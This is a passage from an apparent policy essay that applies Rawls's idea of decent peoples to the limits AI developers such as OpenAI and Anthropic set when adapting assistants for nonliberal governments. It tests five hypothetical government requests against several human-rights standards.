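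The argument weakens as people come to depend on AI. If a country's hospitals and courts relied on a company's system, withdrawing it would resemble an economic sanction, harming patients before it affected ministers. An AI agent could also do more than refuse a request, for example by canceling a payment or reporting its user to someone abroad. A company could reasonably use a long list of rights to decide which requests to refuse and a very short one to decide when to do anything more drastic. Bajgar and Horenovsky have a better reason than most companies to start with few rights, because their list would become binding international regulation.

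#### Respect for self-governing peoples

A people's right to govern itself does not obviously include a right to a foreign company's help. A company that refused to help Kazanistan screen judges by religion could say that it was only using the freedom Rawls gives to everyone outside government (pp. 84–85).

But a company with customers in nearly every country is not much like a private citizen. *Legal Alignment for Safe and Ethical AI* (2026) warns that the organizations controlling the design and distribution of AI could exercise arbitrary power over users and everyone else their systems affect. *Positive Alignment* (2026) warns that a worldwide system with a single moral doctrine would reproduce "cultural hegemony at scale." Rawls's peoples live under the same principles they apply to each other, whereas a company that sets terms for every country accepts no comparable terms itself, and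 few of the people affected have any say in who runs it. If only a few companies supply most of the world's AI, this imbalance is a serious reason for them to require less.

Shortening the list may not solve this problem, however. The objection that a company in California should not decide for Kazanistan also applies to a list of four rights written in California. A procedure that gives Kazanistan's people a part in the decision would answer the objection more directly. But Kazeev and Phan object that any negotiation over standards may approve unacceptable values if the participants hold them. In Buchanan's society, where women and the lowest caste have no voice, a national constitution for AI would probably repeat the exclusion. A fair procedure requires that people can speak freely and that every group takes part, and Rawls's list includes neither right.

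#### A list that needs no liberal premises

Rawls wants decent peoples to be able to accept human rights without first agreeing that persons are free and equal (p. 68). The same concern applies almost as strongly to AI, because people with very different religions and philosophies will use the same system. The first generation of proposals did not fully address it. Gabriel, for example, introduces his search for shared principles with the premise that people are free and equal, which Rawls does not assume decent peoples accept.

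People may also mistake a familiar morality for a neutral one. Neuman points out that when a model's answers constantly appeal to rights, tolerance and equality, they may reflect cosmopolitan liberalism, perhaps because of the texts or methods its developers used to train it. He accepts that these values may be defensible, but does not accept that they are unbiased. Kazeev and Phan concede something similar about their own floor. They defend it by arguing that a system's answers can be tested against facts and outcomes, whatever tradition the demand for accuracy comes from.

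However, avoiding liberal premises limits the arguments one can give for a right more than the number of rights one can include. A Muslim might support universal education because Islam values the intellect, and a government might support it because it wants skilled workers, but neither has to believe in political equality. *Positive Alignment* suggests that values recurring across many cultures include bodily and psychological safety, relationships, and taking part in a moral community. That list is partly wider than Rawls's, and it does not depend on a theory of democratic citizenship. Equal political rights are much harder to defend without such a theory, so avoiding liberal premises is a reason to leave them out.

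#### Reform from within

Rawls expects decent peoples to reform themselves more readily if outsiders respect them (pp. 61–62). A foreign government can show respect by leaving a people alone. An AI system that people use every day cannot do this in the same way, because it influences them both when it helps and when it refuses. Kazeev and Phan argue that a system trained to follow local preferences would strengthen bad institutions by producing fluent justifications for them and ready-made advice for living with them. They support this with research on how values and institutions reinforce each other rather than evidence about AI, so their claim, like Rawls's, remains a prediction.

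If reform should come from within, people in the country need to be able to argue for it. A system that refused to help Kazanistan's women argue against the official interpretation of the common good would obstruct the kind of reform Rawls describes (p. 78). His prediction therefore gives a developer a reason to add some freedom of expression and access to education. It gives less reason to lecture users about their institutions, since lecturing may cause the resentment he warns about and persuade the government to ban the system.

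### Who holds the duty

Rawls's human rights are mainly standards for societies and their governments, and human rights law also developed mainly to regulate how states treat individuals. Gabriel says this makes it unclear how human rights translate into guidance for an AI system. For example, a state can violate the right to a fair trial by abolishing its courts, but an AI assistant has no courts, so it is not obvious what respecting that right would mean for the assistant or the company behind it.

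For companies, Prabhakaran and colleagues cite the 2011 United Nations Guiding Principles on Business and Human Rights, which give businesses a responsibility to respect human rights, including by identifying the risks their products create and preventing or reducing them. Bajgar and Horenovsky also place duties on developers, and want safeguards built into the systems. *Toward Human Rights Benchmarking for LLMs* (2026) aims more modestly to test whether models recognize violations of norms that others have a legal obligation to uphold. That division of work seems sensible, because nobody can put a language model on trial, and treating it as the responsible party might let its developer or the official who used it avoid blame.

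Separating the duties also makes Gabriel's trade-off between negative and positive rights less stark. Although only a state can provide every child with a school, anyone can refrain from helping to keep children out. A developer could therefore include the right to education on the list and still give an assistant only a negative duty. It could train the assistant not to help officials find and expel girls from secondary school, without requiring it to advance education wherever it can.

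Negative duties have a practical advantage. Kazeev and Phan observe that a system can nearly always satisfy all its constraints by refusing a request. If it also had to promote health, education and free expression, these aims could conflict, and refusing would not resolve the conflict. Vazquez Llorente and colleagues treat clashes between rights as an unsolved problem and suggest rules to keep agents from settling them alone. Refusal is less reliable for an agent already running something important, such as a hospital's supply of medicines, because stopping may itself lead to deaths.

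A long list of negative duties still requires judgment about what counts as helping someone violate a right. A clerk who uses an assistant to format a list of names may not know that the police will use it to arrest members of a minority, and the assistant may have no way to find out. The more rights a developer includes, the more often its system will have to guess at such purposes, and the more innocent users it will turn away. People also need somewhere to complain when a system wrongly refuses them or helps someone else harm them. Bajgar and Horenovsky's adjudicators could hear these complaints, but governments would first have to agree on which rights the adjudicators should enforce.

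## An AI assistant adapted for a nonliberal country: the lists applied to five requests

The American AI companies OpenAI and Anthropic have each published principles for how their assistants should behave, including limits that no customer may remove. A government that wants an assistant adapted to its own laws and values has to negotiate within these limits.

### What OpenAI and Anthropic will not change

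OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, calls its principles the Model Spec. The latest version, dated October 29, 2026, organizes the guidance around five values, including faithfulness to human intent and harm minimization (OpenAI, *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*). According to Infobae's *ChatGPT ahora tiene su propio manual de ética y valores* (2026), OpenAI sets the outer limits, developers who build products on its models give instructions within those limits, and users give instructions within what the developers leave open.

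The Spec also contains "red-line principles," which are commitments about how OpenAI will let anyone use its models. According to thezvi, in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, a blogger's comparison of the old and new versions, the October update left them unchanged. OpenAI's *Making AI work for everyone, everywhere* (2026), a statement on adapting its models to different countries, calls human rights "paramount" to the company's mission. It does not list the rights, but it makes three commitments that cover every deployment:

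- OpenAI will not allow its models to enable severe harms such as violence, terrorism, persecution or mass surveillance.
- It will not allow anyone to use them for targeted or scaled exclusion, for manipulation, or to erode participation in civic processes.
- It will safeguard people's privacy when they use AI.

OpenAI promises more for products it offers directly to consumers, such as ChatGPT. Adapting ChatGPT to a country may change its language or tone, but not the substance or balance of the facts it presents. If the law requires OpenAI to leave something out, the answer must include a notice of what kind of information is missing and why. These promises would probably not cover an assistant that a government runs for itself.

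Local law can still affect ChatGPT. OpenAI's *Model Spec* (October 2025) says that localization should never override the more binding rules "except as it relates to legal compliance." A government can use this exception by passing a censorship law. But the exception applies to the promises about consumer products, and the ban on enabling persecution has no similar exception.

In March 2026, OpenAI argued against letting its models refuse more than they do. It said that training them to obey or disobey according to its own view of what is good for society would mean judging moral questions on a very broad scale. This concern resembles Rawls's reluctance to make liberal justice a condition of good standing. But OpenAI, like Rawls, is still willing to make some of these judgments, as the red lines show.

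Anthropic, which makes the assistant Claude, relies less on rules. Its 2023 constitution was a list of principles from sources that included the Universal Declaration and Apple's terms of service (Fortune, 2026). In January 2026, Anthropic replaced it with *Claude's Constitution* (2026), which includes some "hard constraints," or high-stakes behaviors that Claude should never engage in, such as helping with a bioweapons attack. On most other matters, Anthropic wants Claude to weigh the values at stake as a good and wise agent would.

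Yuval Shany (2026), a fellow at Oxford's Institute for Ethics in AI, asks what Claude's new constitution lacks by not naming human rights explicitly, and what this could mean when governments use AI for surveillance or in war. Skeadas, Levine and colleagues, in *Examining Constitutional AI*, recommend that Anthropic cite human rights law and the United Nations principles on business and human rights. Naming human rights would give outsiders a public standard for criticizing Claude's judgments, though it would not by itself make Claude behave better. Without such a standard, governments and the people they govern have difficulty predicting what Claude will refuse.

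Both companies' documents describe how the companies intend their models to behave. OpenAI acknowledges that its current models do not fully follow the updated Spec, according to CNA's *OpenAI says human intent at center of updated AI model guidelines*.

### National versions for Estonia and the United Arab Emirates

In May 2025, OpenAI announced OpenAI for Countries, a program that initially aimed for 10 projects with individual countries or regions. It promised AI "of, by and for the needs of each particular country." Axios' *OpenAI launches global push for democratic AI* (2025) noted that nobody yet knew how far the company would go in customizing ChatGPT, which mattered to governments choosing between American and Chinese systems.

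OpenAI has confirmed one national version of ChatGPT. In February 2026, it said it was testing a version for students in Estonia that incorporates the local curriculum and teaching methods. Estonia is a liberal democracy, and a school curriculum seldom conflicts with anyone's human rights, so we can infer little from this pilot about what OpenAI would do for a nonliberal government.

A project in the United Arab Emirates, a federation of monarchies, is much closer to the problem. On the day OpenAI published its statement on localization, the news site Semafor reported that the company was working with G42, an AI conglomerate in Abu Dhabi, on a version of ChatGPT for the Emirates (Albergotti, 2026, *OpenAI in talks with Abu Dhabi’s G42 to create specialized ChatGPT version*). OpenAI officials told Semafor that this version was for the government's own use. Other claims in the report have weaker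 support. Unnamed people familiar with the project said the version would accommodate the country's political outlook and speech restrictions, and one person who worked on it said the Emirates hoped it would take a political line consistent with the monarchy's. The two sides were still working out the details, so the report does not show that OpenAI agreed to this.

Residents of the Emirates would keep the global version of ChatGPT. Where local law prohibits certain content, OpenAI plans to follow the law and tell users that it is doing so. Albergotti also explains that OpenAI adapts ChatGPT to a country by giving an existing model some further training, which costs far less than building a new one. This makes national versions more practical than Gabriel expected.

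### Five requests from a government like Kazanistan's

Suppose that a government resembling Kazanistan's wants an assistant for its general public. It asks a developer to make the assistant do five things:

- answer religious questions from an Islamic standpoint by default;
- decline to criticize the rulers or help users criticize them;
- withhold information about leaving or changing one's religion;
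- rank women below men when it screens applicants for jobs;
- identify members of a minority from their messages so that the police can detain them.

The table applies four standards to these requests: Rawls's short list, the articles of the Universal Declaration that he calls human rights proper, the whole Declaration, and OpenAI's rules. It leaves out Anthropic's constitution because that document mostly calls for judgment, and its published example of a hard constraint has nothing to do with these requests. "Refuse" means that by complying, the developer would help someone violate the standard. "Allow" means only that the standard gives no reason to refuse, since none of the four requires a company to do what a government asks.

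| Request | Short list (p. 65) | Articles 3–18 | Whole Declaration | OpenAI's rules |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Islamic standpoint by default | Allow | Allow | Allow if users can get other views | Allow in a developer's product; probably refuse in ChatGPT |
| Decline criticism of the rulers | Allow | Allow, except perhaps for religious criticism | Refuse | Open |
| Withhold information on leaving or changing religion | Open | Probably refuse | Refuse | Refuse in ChatGPT if hidden; otherwise open |
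| Rank women lower for jobs | Allow if the rule is public and even | Open | Refuse | Refuse |
| Identify a minority for detention | Refuse | Refuse | Refuse | Refuse |

The four standards give the same answer only for the request about detention. Their answers nearly match for the Islamic default and differ for the other three requests.

#### The Islamic default

Rawls's list is compatible with an established religion (p. 65), and a default answer does not prevent anyone from practicing another. No article of the Universal Declaration prohibits an established religion either. Article 18 protects believers but does not require public institutions to be neutral. The whole Declaration would be a reason to refuse if the assistant withheld other views when asked for them, or if it answered Muslims' questions about their faith but not Christians'.

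OpenAI's rules are stricter than the Declaration here. According to Infobae, developers and users may explicitly ask for a particular perspective, but the model should not infer that someone wants one just from what it thinks they would like to hear. In an example from the Spec, which thezvi discusses, a user who once mentioned being a committed Democrat asks about a Supreme Court decision and should still get a balanced account. By the same reasoning, ChatGPT should not assume that a user who has mentioned going to a mosque wants every religious question answered from within Islam.

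A ministry that built its own product on OpenAI's models could give the instruction openly. OpenAI has promised never to deliberately compromise objectivity through its own standing instructions in ChatGPT, so there it would probably have to leave the choice to each user. Many questions, such as what Islam teaches about inheritance, should get much the same answer either way, but the question of whether the Quran is the word of God should not.

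#### Criticism of the rulers

Rawls's list contains no right to free expression. It protects freedom of thought, but a person can think freely about the rulers without an assistant's help. The request also doesn't violate formal equality if the assistant treats every user the same. Articles 3 to 18 give almost the same result because free expression is in Article 19. A possible exception is a preacher who says that the rulers have broken God's law, since Article 18 protects the teaching of a religion.

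The full Declaration rules out the request. Article 19 protects the freedom to seek, receive and impart ideas through any medium, and a developer that silenced criticism at a government's request would help restrict that freedom. The government might cite Article 29, which permits legal limits on rights only to meet the requirements of morality and public order "in a democratic society," but those requirements hardly include protecting rulers from criticism.

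OpenAI's published principles do not settle this case. One of OpenAI's red lines prohibits eroding participation in civic processes, and an assistant that refused to help anyone write to an official about a bad law would seem to do that. But OpenAI also plans to follow local bans on content in ChatGPT and tell users about them. If Kazanistan made it a crime to insult the rulers, OpenAI would have to decide whether complying with that law crossed its own red line.

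Rawls's theory as a whole permits less than his short list of rights does, because a decent people's officials must hear dissent and answer it (p. 72). If one assistant refuses to write complaints, people can still make them in other ways. But if citizens commonly used it to write to officials and prepare for assemblies, the refusal would make dissent harder for those who find writing difficult. The government would be discouraging objections it has a duty to hear, so its request would conflict with decency even though it passes the short list.

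The government could ask for a narrower restriction. Since officials need not answer dissent that rejects the common good idea itself, the assistant might help users object to particular laws but not help them campaign for a secular constitution. This would fit the consultation requirement better, but the assistant would have to decide which objections go too far, often from a few sentences, and the government would have an interest in having it refuse the doubtful cases.

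#### Leaving or changing one's religion

The short list gives no clear answer here because Rawls never says whether a member of the established religion may leave it. If conversion is legal and people can easily read about it elsewhere, an assistant's silence leaves their liberty of conscience mostly intact. If the state punishes converts, it is persecuting them, and an assistant that hides the punishment may lead someone to reveal a change of belief to an official who could have them punished.

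Article 18 explicitly includes the freedom to change one's religion, and people can't make much use of that freedom if they don't know they have it. Articles 3 to 18 therefore probably support a refusal. A developer could instead read Article 18 as protecting only the act of converting, with access to information falling under Article 19, which is outside the range Rawls endorses. The whole Declaration clearly supports a refusal because it includes Article 19.

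OpenAI's rules would require the company to tell ChatGPT users that it had left something out and why. Albergotti gives a similar hypothetical case, in which a country bans the promotion of LGBTQ content and a user who asks about gay rights gets a message that the request violates local law. Such a notice might defeat the government's purpose, because the user would learn that there is something to find out. OpenAI also promises ChatGPT users easy access to trustworthy safety-critical information. A warning that converts face prison would seem to qualify, even if local law forbids the assistant to give it, and OpenAI's principles do not settle that conflict.

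#### Ranking women lower for jobs

The request about jobs differs from those about religion and criticism because the assistant would itself carry out the unequal treatment. Formal equality offers women little protection here, since software can apply a sexist rule more consistently than any official. But a secret ranking would violate the short list if the country's published law gives jobs to the best qualified applicant, because marking women down would break the rule that officials claim to follow. A ranking that left women without the means of subsistence would also violate the list.

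Rawls's remarks about equal justice for women (pp. 110–118) suggest that he would have opposed even a public rule of this kind. A developer who used only the list on page 65 would miss these remarks.

Articles 3 to 18 forbid the ranking if one reads Article 7 literally, but perhaps not if one reads it to fit the short list. The whole Declaration clearly forbids the ranking, because Article 2 rules out distinctions based on sex and Article 23 protects free choice of employment.

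OpenAI does not allow "scaled exclusion" in any deployment. Its statement on localization does not define the phrase, and one could argue about whether it covers a preference that only broke ties between equal candidates. But a system that placed every woman in a country below equally qualified men would be hard to describe as anything else. It would make no difference if the government ran the system itself.

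#### Identifying a minority for detention

Kazanistan, as Rawls describes it, would never make this request, because its minorities live without fear. Any government that made it would already have stopped being decent in Rawls's sense.

The short list doesn't mention arbitrary arrest, but a right to liberty and security would mean very little if the police could detain people for belonging to a group. If the minority is religious, Rawls's ban on persecution applies directly (p. 74). Article 9 of the Declaration prohibits arbitrary detention, and Article 12 prohibits arbitrary interference with correspondence. OpenAI's red lines explicitly prohibit persecution and mass surveillance.

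The four standards agree partly because the government has said what the tool is for. If it had asked only for a tool that sorts messages by dialect, without mentioning the police, the short list would give the developer no reason to refuse, because it contains no right to privacy. Article 12 would still give a reason if the messages were private, and so would OpenAI's commitments on surveillance and privacy, even if the developer didn't know what the government planned to do with the results. A developer that relied only on the short list would have to discover the purpose before it could object.

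The developer's refusal would not necessarily protect the minority, because the government could download a small open model and train it to sort messages. Albergotti expects governments to have trouble controlling such models because anyone can download and adapt them, including dissidents. Refusing would still keep the developer from taking part in the detentions, and it might delay them.

### What is missing without consultation and emigration

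A developer that takes only the short list from Rawls, without the other conditions of decency, would use a more permissive standard than he did. Suppose Kazanistan and a benevolent absolutism both want an assistant that declines to criticize the rulers. The short list allows this in both countries, but it does more harm in the absolutism. In Kazanistan, people who cannot get the assistant's help can still take their complaint to an assembly. The absolutism has no assembly, so the assistant may have been one of the few places where people there could work out an objection.

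Consultation also affects how much weight a request deserves. If Kazanistan's government had asked every group about the Islamic default, and the bodies representing non-Muslims had accepted it, the developer would have good evidence that the request came from the people as a whole. The reported negotiations over the Emirates' version provide no such evidence. G42's chairman is the president's brother and the government's national security adviser, so the company negotiating with OpenAI is close to the rulers whom residents might want to criticize.

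Emigration matters most for the request about religion, since Rawls relies on it partly to make up for unequal religious liberty (p. 74). A Muslim in Kazanistan who has lost her faith might ask which countries would admit her and whether she could live there openly as an unbeliever. An assistant that withheld everything about leaving Islam would probably refuse to answer. She would still have a legal right to emigrate, but would find it harder to use. Article 13 of the Declaration, which protects the right to leave any country, gives a developer a reason to object, but the list on page 65 does not.

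A developer could restore part of what is missing by adding two rules to the short list. Under the first, no instruction could stop the assistant from helping a user complain to her own officials. Under the second, none could stop it from explaining accurately how to leave the country. Neither rule depends on liberal ideas about free and equal citizens, since Rawls expects every decent people to hear dissent and permit emigration. The rules would require the developer to reject the request about criticism, at least as it applies to petitions, and the request about religion as it applies to moving abroad. The assistant could still refuse to write a satire of the rulers. The rules also would not affect the ranking of women, unless the developer insisted on hearing from a body in which women had a majority.

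The rules would only keep the assistant from obstructing people. It can help someone write a petition or explain another country's visa requirements, but it cannot make an official answer or get anyone admitted. Before agreeing to adapt an assistant, a developer could therefore ask the government which bodies hear complaints, whether they have ever changed a decision, and whether people who want to leave can do so.
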